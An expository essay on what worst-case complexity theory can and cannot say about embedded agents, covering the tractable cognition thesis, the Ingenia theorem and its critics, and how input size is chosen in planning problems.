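# Measuring computational complexity for agents that persist and act in a world

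## What computational complexity measures, and what an embedded agent is

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them, chiefly time and memory. It grew out of work by Turing, Church, Gödel and others in the 1930s on what a machine can compute at all. It became a separate field in the 1960s, when digital computers had made it urgent to know which computable problems people could solve in practice. Hartmanis and Stearns gave systematic definitions of time and memory use in 1965. The usual measure is still the largest number of steps a program takes on any input of a given length.

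An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and produces actions, such as a delivery robot, an animal, or a program that trades shares. Researchers often apply results about problems to agents, for example to argue that some task is too hard for any brain or machine. But unlike the machine in the textbook definitions, an agent has a past, its actions help cause its later inputs, and it is a physical part of the world in which it acts. How much the results imply about agents therefore depends on exactly what the theory measures and what an agent is.

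### One string in, one answer out

Suppose a delivery robot has a list of cities, the distance between each pair, and a limit b on how far it can drive. It has to decide whether there is a round trip that visits every city once and is no longer than b. This is the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

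For a complexity theorist the problem is not this robot's map. It is the infinite set of all maps and limits for which the answer is yes, each in the form of a finite string of symbols. A single string is an instance, and its length n is the input size. The machine is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape for memory. It starts in a fixed state with only the instance on its tape, computes, halts, and accepts or rejects. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of a million-dollar prize question, writes t(w) for the number of steps on a string w and defines the running time as

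T(n) = max { t(w) : w is a string of length n }.

This is worst-case complexity. Because of the "max", if a program answers at once on every map of size n except one, T(n) is the number of steps it takes on that slow map. Worst-case memory is defined the same way, with tape cells in place of steps. The complexity of a problem, as opposed to a program, is the worst-case time or memory of the best program for it, ignoring constant factors.

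The obvious program for route planning tries every order of the cities, and twenty cities have up to 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Bellman showed in 1962 that solving smaller pieces of the problem and storing the results reduces the work for n cities to the order of 2ⁿn² steps, roughly 400 million for twenty. Each additional city still more than doubles the work.

### P, NP, PSPACE and advice

A problem is in P, for "polynomial time", if some machine decides it with T(n) ≤ nᵏ + k for a fixed number k. It is in NP if every yes-instance has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time. That is, w is a yes-instance exactly when there is a string y, no longer than |w|ᵏ, such that the pair (w, y) passes the check. For route planning, the certificate is a tour, which the machine checks by adding up the legs and comparing the total with b. The definition of NP doesn't require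 that a machine can also find the tour in polynomial time.

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation from one problem to another that preserves the answer. For example, the question of whether a subway network has a round trip that visits every station exactly once reduces to route planning. The stations become cities, with neighbouring stations at distance 1 and all other pairs at distance 2, and b is the number of stations. A tour within the limit exists exactly when the subway trip does, so any fast program for route planning would also settle the subway question. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook and Levin independently found the first natural NP-complete problems in the early 1970s, among them satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Karp soon linked satisfiability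 to route planning by a chain of reductions.

PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can decide with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, because a machine can try certificates one after another and reuse the same memory. Deciding who can win a game is a typical PSPACE problem. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position on an n × n board with a fixed number of rounds. A winning strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, so such problems are closer than route planning to the situation of an agent in a world that responds to its actions.

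A problem is intractable if no program solves all its instances in polynomial time. Mathematicians have proved this for some problems, including the hardest ones solvable in exponential time. For NP-complete problems, it rests on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time. Both companies then proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the proof. The refutation removes the basis for arguments that used the stronger hypothesis to show that a task takes fully exponential time, but arguments that a task takes more than polynomial time have the same basis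 as before.

The standard theory also represents outside help, as advice: an extra string that the machine receives with its input and that depends only on the input's length. P/poly is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. The advice need not be computable, so the class includes some undecidable problems. Arora and Barak (2007) give an example in their textbook *Computational Complexity*. It has only one possible yes-instance at each length, so a single bit of advice per length settles it. They also imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that searches for a small circuit able to solve satisfiability for formulas of up to 100,000 variables, and then puts the circuit on a chip.

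There is evidence against having such a shortcut at every length. Karp and Lipton proved that if all of NP were in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes above NP, would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists do not expect. Advice also differs from what a robot ordinarily learns, because one advice string has to work for every map of a given length and cannot be tailored to the roadworks on a particular map.

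### Why the model has this shape

P contains the same problems whether it is defined using a Turing machine or almost any other conventional computer. Cook explains that a Turing machine can simulate computers with many tapes or with random-access memory by squaring or cubing the running time, and the cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Quantum computers are the likely exception, since they can factor integers in polynomial time and no known conventional method can.

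*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) points out that a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time. An engineer can therefore bound the running time of a large program from the running times of its parts, without analyzing each part again.

Mole (2025) observes in *Computational Complexity*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, that any problem looks easy on instances whose answers are already stored in a table. Speed on those instances reflects the table rather than the difficulty of the problem. Complexity theory uses the worst case partly to avoid this mistake. A worst-case bound also gives a guarantee that holds for every input, even one chosen maliciously.

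A drawback of using the maximum is that it may occur on inputs nobody meets. Mole gives the example of Tetris. The proof that certain Tetris questions are hard translates NP-hard logic problems into sequences of blocks that bear little relation to the random ones players see. Cook acknowledges that even if P ≠ NP, every NP problem might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow similarly argues in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers and neural networks that do fine on the problems people care about.

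Polynomial time is a good but imperfect proxy for feasibility. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is far too slow to run even at n = 10, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps runs in exponential time but would be quick on any input of ordinary size. The proxy works mostly because natural problems seldom have such running times. A proof that a problem is intractable rules out a method that is always right and always fast, but methods that are usually right or usually fast may still exist.

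### The agent and its loop

An agent receives its input one observation at a time rather than all at once. At each step k, it produces an action aₖ and the environment returns an observation oₖ. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history, and the environment is the corresponding rule for the next observation. Many versions of this model add a reward, a number whose total the agent should maximize.

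The standard model can treat an agent's history as an input string, so computing the next action from it is an ordinary problem with a running time T(n). This analysis is sound, but the input grows with every step. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 4ᵏ histories of k steps, which is more than 10¹⁸ by step 30.

Real agents act on an internal state, which is whatever they store from one step to the next, rather than rereading their whole past. The robot's state might include its map, yesterday's tour and a note that a bridge is closed. With b bits of storage, the robot can be in at most 2ᵇ states, so it must eventually treat some different histories alike.

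### Alexei and Emmy

The loop still cleanly separates the agent from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that this separation is an idealisation and uses two characters to explain what it leaves out.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can model the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

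The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits the history so far, gives more weight to environments described by shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, which makes it computationally more powerful than any environment it considers.

Emmy is an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of embedded agents. They have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. These properties are related. Emmy can rebuild herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than Emmy might contain copies of her, which would make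 it unclear which actions are hers.

The lack of a clear boundary between agent and environment causes problems even in simple decisions. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. If it knows its own program, it may know that it will take the ten. The probability of taking the five is then zero, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking it gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

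Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse case, an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the five. S would then be true, though its second half would hold only because the agent never takes the ten. The agent can prove that a proof of S would make S true, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, it follows that S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the five, so the mistake comes from searching longer rather than from a lack of resources.

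An agent larger than its world can store an exact model of it and think through every course of action. Emmy cannot, because a complete model of her world would include a complete model of Emmy. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a small agent might still know the true laws and starting conditions of its universe, since these could fit in a short description. It could nonetheless lack the computation to work out more than a rough idea of what follows from them.

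The model can also change what it describes. MIRI gives the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no amount of care can make the map accurate.

*Embedded Agency* informally surveys obstacles and offers no replacement for T(n). It is useful here because it shows how much the standard model assumes.

### Five assumptions that an agent breaks

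The standard model assumes one fixed input, complete before the computation begins. The robot gets its input in instalments, and which instalment comes next depends partly on where it drove. The model also assumes a blank start. The program may contain anything its designer put there, but nothing is left over from earlier runs, whereas the robot starts Tuesday with whatever it kept from Monday. (A later section takes up machines with persistent memory.)

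A machine that decides a problem must also halt with an answer, and T(n) counts the steps until it does. A robot that works for years gives thousands of answers but no final one. We can still count its steps per action or per year, but these are different quantities, and the definition of T(n) does not determine which one matters.

T(n) takes the maximum over all strings of length n, treating each separately, as if any of them could come next regardless of what came before. The robot's inputs, however, depend on earlier inputs and on its own actions. Today's map is mostly the same as yesterday's, and a robot that avoids the old town will rarely have to solve routing problems there. This dependence can also make the robot's problems harder, if a rival watches it and sends it the orders it handles worst.

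Finally, the model has no world beyond the tape. The tape changes only when the machine writes on it, and the machine's program never changes. The robot, however, can chalk a mark on a wall, ask a driver for directions or have a faster processor fitted, and a collision can damage its processor.

An agent does not always break all five. When a robot receives an unfamiliar map, has nothing useful in memory, and must give a correct yes or no answer before it moves or asks anyone, it is in the same position as the standard machine. If route planning is intractable, no program for that robot can be both correct and fast on every such map.

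## Arguments that a task is too hard for any agent

Some researchers argue from the intractability of a problem that no brain or machine can perform a certain task at all. Getting from "problem X is intractable" to "no agent does X" takes four more premises:

1. Doing the task means solving X exactly, on every instance.
2. The agent is a computer in the relevant sense, at most polynomially faster than a Turing machine.
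3. The agent actually meets hard instances of X.
4. Those instances are large enough for the growth in running time to matter.

A parcel company can plan its deliveries even though route planning is computationally hard. Its computers satisfy the second premise, but the company doesn't need the very shortest route, and the streets of a real town may form an easy instance. For a van with twelve stops, Bellman's method also takes only about 600,000 steps, which any laptop can manage.

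### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists often reason in the opposite direction, starting with something people evidently do and rejecting any theory on which it would require an intractable computation. Marcello Frixione argued for this constraint in 2001, and Iris van Rooij defended it in 2008 as the tractable cognition thesis. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* divides the thesis into the claims that people have limited resources for thinking and that they have only the cognitive capacities those resources can support in a realistic amount of time. Some limit applies even if the body and surroundings do part of the brain's work, since they are finite too. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* extends the constraint to artificial systems for the same reason.

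The thesis applies even to the most general description of what an agent does. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes this as a problem whose input is the agent's representation of its situation and a set of possible actions, and whose output is an action that is rational given these. Some special cases of this problem are NP-hard or worse, so the thesis rules out theories on which people always choose rationally in those cases. Saying that evolution has fitted people to their surroundings does not by itself answer this objection, because finding such a fit can also be intractable, as a later section explains.

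A theory that fails the tractability test may only need revising. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal choosing among feeding sites, a problem that is intractable in general. A researcher can make the theory tractable by supposing that the animal considers at most five sites, or that it copes with more only when each site has enough food relative to the effort of travel. Parameterised complexity, covered in the next section, makes such restrictions precise. The revised theory also makes a new prediction, that the animal's performance will break down outside those limits.

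Worst-case complexity can soundly be used against a theory of foraging. The theory makes a claim about every input in its domain, so one family of hard inputs is enough to refute it. Refuting the theory does not imply that the animal cannot find food.

Arguments about what agents cannot do are less reliable. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which beliefs a new event bears on. This problem is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Fodor doesn't claim people always solve it exactly. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that human-level thought may be intractable.

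Jakob Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024) makes a similar argument about moral reasoning. It finds that most of the problems an agent must solve to follow an ethical theory run into tractability problems, whether the theory judges acts by consequences, rules or character. As with foraging, this counts against treating such a theory as a complete decision procedure, but it doesn't show that nobody can act well.

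### Learning to behave like a person

If minds compute only tractable functions, the complexity of those functions cannot rule out a machine that computes them too. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) instead locates the difficulty in finding the right program rather than in running it. Its theorem holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time.

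An imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build a system that behaves like a person by learning from examples of what people do. This problem is called AI-by-Learning. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits, and the pairs come from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that are human-like in situation s.

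Given a number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the sampling,

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. δ and ε can be any non-negligible functions, meaning that for large n they are at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

This is a very low bar. If 4 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random guessing succeeds about 0.4% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n, a program needs to get only 1.4% of situations right to pass. Ingenia also has data free of noise and bias, may use any present or future learning method, and knows that a suitable program exists. Real engineers work under worse conditions, so van Rooij and colleagues treat the difficulty of Ingenia's problem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

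Ingenia wants a program that is a fixed map from situations to behaviours, so s must include anything from the past that affects behaviour. The paper's example of human generality is someone who wonders why a chess opponent left the room angrily and later draws on the event in a novel. A description of the novelist's current surroundings would not be enough to predict that. The definition requires only that s encode "the relevant information". If this means the person's whole history, n grows with every step of the person's life. If it means a summary, such as the person's internal state, then Ingenia's perfect data must include the contents of people's memories. The proof works the same way on either reading because the hard cases it uses have no past.

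Those hard cases come from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a size limit k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. The input comes with a guarantee that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

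The task is to decide which case holds. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the advantage over coin-flipping in the second case is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The two cases are therefore very different, but a hidden pattern can look like noise to anyone who hasn't found it, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the cases apart is intractable.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, she could treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K = k, and run M to get a program A. She would then test A on fresh samples, repeat this many times, and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, each run has a non-negligible chance of finding one that beats a coin flip by ε(n), so enough runs make success almost certain. If none exists, any program that only seemed to work will fail on the fresh samples. Because ε(n) is at least 1/nᵈ, she needs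 only polynomially many runs and samples.

M would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. On the standard assumption that no such algorithm exists, M cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

They conclude that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from human data, that claims that such AI is inevitable are false, and that any system built in the near future is a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that splitting up the job would not help, because a fast way of learning the parts and combining them would be a fast way of learning the whole.

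### Human behaviour and arbitrary distributions

The reduction works only if M can learn from whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) contends that the argument fails on this point. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, published this reply in 2026.

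Guerzhoy's main point is that D stands for two different things. In the informal argument it is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, and in the proof it is any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the bit strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but the paper's conclusion requires showing that every fast method fails on the human one.

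Guerzhoy illustrates this by applying the proof to other tasks. The mathematics isn't specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no fast method can learn to label them, but a neural network did so in 2012. It would imply the same about telling dark pictures from bright ones, which takes a few lines of code.

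If a defender says the theorem doesn't apply to ImageNet, because the theorem is about growing n and ImageNet is one finite collection, then it's hard to see why it should apply to human behaviour, which is also one particular distribution. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logical formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete.

Under the standard definitions, it makes no sense to call a single distribution of this kind intractable to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates human behaviour. If K is large enough, a "learning method" that ignores its data and prints that program solves AI-by-Learning very quickly for the human distribution. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but it exists, and a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists.

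Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated it as significant that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample. This restriction excludes very little, because a fast program can produce gibberish that no person would utter, or the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, from which nobody can feasibly work out the inputs.

A more promising repair would be to show that human behaviour itself contains patterns of this kind. People can follow many algorithms with pen and paper, and some of these may be as hard to learn from examples as a hash function. Guerzhoy, however, doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. The patterns may also be much easier to learn if the data include people's written working or computer code for the procedures they follow. Leaving such material out on purpose would prove little about human thought, just as it proves little that nobody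 can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that the sender uses only once.

The low bar makes this repair even harder. Success in AI-by-Learning is averaged over situations, so a program that gets 1% of them right, such as ordinary greetings, and guesses in the rest already beats chance by almost one percentage point. For the repair to work, unlearnable behaviour would have to make up nearly everything people do.

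Language models trained on human writing now converse on almost any subject and produce original mathematical proofs, which random guessing could never achieve. Their performance is consistent with the theorem but contradicts the paper's further claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Van Rooij and colleagues cite rigorous tests in which AI systems behave differently from people, but a system can differ from people and still perform far better than chance.

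Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Every learning method has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others, and the network that succeeded on ImageNet had biases that suited natural images. People may never find biases that suit human behaviour as a whole, but no one has proved that this is impossible.

In the 2026 paper on scepticism, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is weaker than the objection to the proof. Evolution had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, and we can't tell from one success how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Evolution also only had to produce creatures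 that survived and reproduced, not match a given distribution of behaviour.

### Ways around a true theorem

Even a hardness theorem about the right problem may not limit an agent much. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies to Ramez Naam and others who argue that AI will not change the world quickly because it will face the same intractable problems as people. In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, they assume that most important tasks are intractable, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals. They also assume that solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. Some of Gwern's replies are much stronger than others.

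The best objections to these arguments are that the instances an agent meets may be easy and that an approximate answer may be enough. In the travelling salesman problem, programs have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 one had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company doesn't need to close that gap. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the good things people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. Codes are an exception because their designers choose instances that are meant to be hard.

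Approximation can also be intractable. Suppose the subway network from the previous section has n stations, with neighbouring stations at distance 1, but every other distance is now greater than 10n. A tour that uses only subway connections has length n, and any tour with another kind of leg is more than ten times as long. A program that always came within a factor of ten of the shortest tour would therefore find a subway-only tour whenever one existed, which is an NP-hard problem. Road distances can't follow this pattern, because a driver could always go through neighbouring stations instead. The robot can approximate its route because roads have this special property, which other tasks may lack.

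Approximation doesn't avoid the hardness result for AI-by-Learning, because the problem already requires only slightly better performance than chance. Randomised methods don't help either, because the proof covers them. Gwern also recommends giving up generality and exploiting what is known about the inputs. This does answer van Rooij and colleagues' argument, and it is essentially Guerzhoy's point about the structure of human behaviour.

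The essay emphasizes better code and more hardware, which complexity classes ignore. How much these help depends on how quickly the running time grows with the size of the input. If a program takes n² steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs about thirty times as large. With Bellman's method for route planning, the same speedup raises the limit only from 20 cities to 28.

An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision does well if its owner sticks barcodes to the floor. An intelligence agency can read an encrypted message by stealing the key, exploiting a bug, or intercepting a computer in the post and planting a device in it. Gwern draws such examples from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency. None of these methods makes it easier to factor large numbers, the problem that many codes depend on. So even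 if no agent can factor a given number, an agent may still be able to read the message, and complexity theory bears only on the factoring. An agent may also take up problems that people would never attempt, such as using the pixels of an ordinary photograph to work out where someone took it.

Gwern's point that small advantages compound answers a different claim, that agents facing the same hard problem must end up roughly equal. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. These ratings give Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If no games were drawn, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Yet neither player could play perfectly on ever larger boards. In a passage Gwern quotes, Aaronson notes that P ≠ NP would limit both brains and computers, so it does not show which of them has the better heuristics.

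Gwern concludes that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about what humans, AIs or other agents can do. This is true for agents that can settle for good but imperfect answers, avoid hard instances or reach their goal another way, but not for an agent that has committed to doing none of these, such as a company that promises to quickly find the exact shortest route on any map its customers send.

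## What counts as the size of the input

When a company plans one delivery round, the input size n is the length of its list of cities and distances. An agent that acts for years has no single obvious n. It could be the length of the current observation, the history, or a description of the environment. It could also be the number of possible environment states or the number of steps the agent will take. The same program's running time can be polynomial in one of these and exponential in another, so "this agent's task takes polynomial time" has no definite meaning until someone chooses n.

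### Observations, histories and lifetimes

The current observation is usually the shortest candidate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) suggests that an agent at least as intelligent as a person, seeing through a video camera, would exchange about 2¹⁶ bits with the world at each step and live for about 2³² (four billion) steps. The observation's length is a sensible n for a reflex such as braking when an obstacle appears, but a poor one for route planning, because a bridge that a robot found closed yesterday affects its route today without appearing in today's camera image.

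The history leaves nothing out, but it keeps growing. Suppose a robot's program takes k² operations to choose its k-th action. At step 1,000 that is a million operations, which is nothing. At the end of Hutter's lifetime it is 2⁶⁴, which would occupy a computer that performs a billion operations a second for about 585 years. The program runs in polynomial time, and the robot still slows to a standstill as it ages. (Real agents keep a summary instead, as the next section explains.)

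Sometimes an agent needs only a short stretch of its history. Hutter considers environments that split into independent episodes, such as a series of chess games. The best move then depends only on the current game. If no game lasts more than 200 steps, the agent never needs more than the last 200 steps of history, however many games it plays. The delivery robot can't rely on such a short history, because the bridge may stay closed for weeks.

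The agent's remaining lifetime matters because whether an action is good depends on what can follow it. The direct way to plan is to build a tree that branches on every possible action and observation, then work out the best expected reward from the leaves back to the root. The tree has one leaf for every possible history, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the remaining lifetime.

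An agent that can see exactly which state its environment is in can plan with much less computation. It works out the value of every state with one step left to live, uses those values to work out every state's value with two steps left, and so on. With S states and A actions, each round takes at most about A × S² operations, so the total number of operations grows only in proportion to the agent's lifetime. But if the size of the input is the number of binary digits in the lifetime, even a program that performs one operation per step takes exponential time. A lifetime of 2³² steps, for example, has only 33 digits.

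### Thirty facts and a billion states

A Markov decision process is the standard model of planning under uncertainty. In this model, the probability of each next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent always sees the current state. If the input lists every state with its probabilities and rewards, a planner can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is among the hardest in P.

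Suppose a warehouse robot's world has 30 yes-or-no facts: whether each of ten doors is open, whether each of ten parcels has arrived, and whether each of ten shelves is full. Every combination is a state, so the number of states, S, is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At a billion operations a second, a planner that takes S operations finishes in about a second, and one that takes S² operations finishes in about 37 years. Both running times are polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of facts. With n facts, the planners take 2ⁿ and 4ⁿ operations, so one more door would double the first figure and quadruple the second.

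An engineer would describe this robot with rules, such as "pressing button 3 opens door 3 with probability 0.9 if the power is on", rather than list a billion states, and the whole set of rules might fit on a page. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that with such short descriptions, it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some plan reaches a goal with at least a given probability. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest ones solvable in exponential time. They provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Littman also proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only polynomially many steps, so the lifetime matters here too.

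The polynomial result and the exponential one are compatible because the list is exponentially longer than the rules, so the same number of operations can be polynomial in the list's length and exponential in the rules' length. Similarly, a programmer could make any exponential-time program "polynomial" by padding each input with exponentially many blanks.

For most agents, the length of the rules is a better measure of the input size n than the number of states. The number of states suits a system like a lift, with a few dozen situations that an engineer can list. It also matters for an agent that has to learn the rules by trial and error. Hutter notes that the usual learning methods succeed if there are few states, or if the agent can treat many states as similar.

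EXPTIME-completeness is a worst-case result, and some worlds with short descriptions are easy to plan in. If a robot sets thirty switches at once, and each switch adds its own reward without affecting the others, a planner can solve thirty problems with two states each instead of one with about a billion states.

Real robots rarely see the whole state. For example, a closed door hides what is behind it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete, even if the input lists every state and the agent acts for no more steps than there are states. The agent has to act on what it has seen so far, and the best action at step 20 may depend on something it saw at step 3, so a plan may need a separate action for each history of observations.

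With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always determine whether some plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability. This result doesn't apply to a robot with a finite life, because it has finitely many possible plans. A program could in principle check them all, but for any interesting robot this would take longer than the robot's life.

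### Parameterised complexity

A single n also hides which part of an input makes it hard. Parameterised complexity, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed in the 1990s, uses two numbers: the input size n and a parameter k, such as the number of doors or the length of the plan. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some program solves it in at most

f(k) × nᶜ

steps, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. The function f may be exponential or worse, so the program is practical only when k is small.

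Suppose a city wants to place at most k cameras at junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. This problem is NP-complete. A program can pick any unwatched street, try a camera at one end and then at the other, since one of them must have a camera, and repeat this for the next unwatched street. After k choices it has no cameras left, so it explores at most 2ᵏ combinations. With ten cameras and 1,000 junctions, that is 1,024 combinations, each requiring little more than one pass through the map. Checking every set of ten junctions would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

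Other problems seem to resist this treatment. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. For groups of k people among n users, this takes roughly nᵏ steps, so k is in the exponent. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this was unavoidable, because the exponent would have to grow in proportion to k. The hypothesis's recent refutation removes that argument but doesn't provide a faster way to find the friends.

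Van Rooij's 2008 defence of the tractable cognition thesis replaced polynomial time with fixed-parameter tractability. On this version, a theory of what people do can still be plausible when the problem is NP-hard, if the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some parameter k that stays small in real life. A simple case is the animal in the previous section that considers at most five feeding sites.

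The method can also rule out a suspected source of difficulty. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* models reasoning about thoughts such as "you believe that I believe that you believe" as keeping track of a set of possible situations and updating it after each event. The general problem is PSPACE-complete. It becomes tractable if both the number of updates and the number of alternatives that each one introduces are limited. Limiting the levels of nesting does not make it tractable, although many people assume that nesting is what makes such thoughts hard. With two alternatives per update, three updates multiply the number of situations by at most 8, while thirty can multiply it by a billion.

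A claim of this kind is only as strong as the evidence that k is small. Whether k is small is an empirical question about people and their surroundings, so a proof can't settle it. The definition also sets no limit on how fast f can grow. If f(k) is 2 to the power 2ᵏ, the program is already impractical at k = 7, where f(k) is 2¹²⁸.

### Lookup tables

All these results describe what happens as n grows without limit, but a robot's camera has a fixed number of pixels and its battery eventually runs out. At any fixed input size, a table of answers solves every problem, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is true even of the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. For inputs of one fixed length, some circuit gives all the right answers because it can in effect store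 them.

Aaronson applies the idea to the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He allows 10²⁰ bits of conversation, which is generous because people usually decide within seconds that someone is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a person's next reply beside each one. The table would be finite, so a program that passes the test exists. Aaronson uses this against Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer can do what human mathematicians do. Computability theory can't show that every computer would fail a test of finite length.

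However, the table would not fit inside the observable universe, and Aaronson thinks its size matters most. Anyone who thinks no real computer could pass must claim that every program that could would need time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's size does. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of proving or disproving it. He concedes that letting the conversation grow forever may make no sense, since human conversational capacity is finite. To the extent that it does, he wants to know whether the resources needed grow polynomially or exponentially.

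In the 1980s, several researchers proposed computing a table in advance that listed an action for every possible situation, so that a robot would only have to look up what to do. Ginsberg (1989) replied with a counting argument in *Universal Planning*. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act or wait, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. There are far fewer small circuits than plans, so most plans need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with n. Compression can't change this, because there are also too few short descriptions to cover all the plans.

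For a robot with 30 sensors, the act-or-wait table takes 2³⁰ bits, or about 134 megabytes, and fits on a phone. With 60 sensors it takes 144 petabytes, and with 300 it has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. So the growth rate matters even to a designer who will never add sensors to the robot, because it determines how many sensors the robot can have before the table is too large to store.

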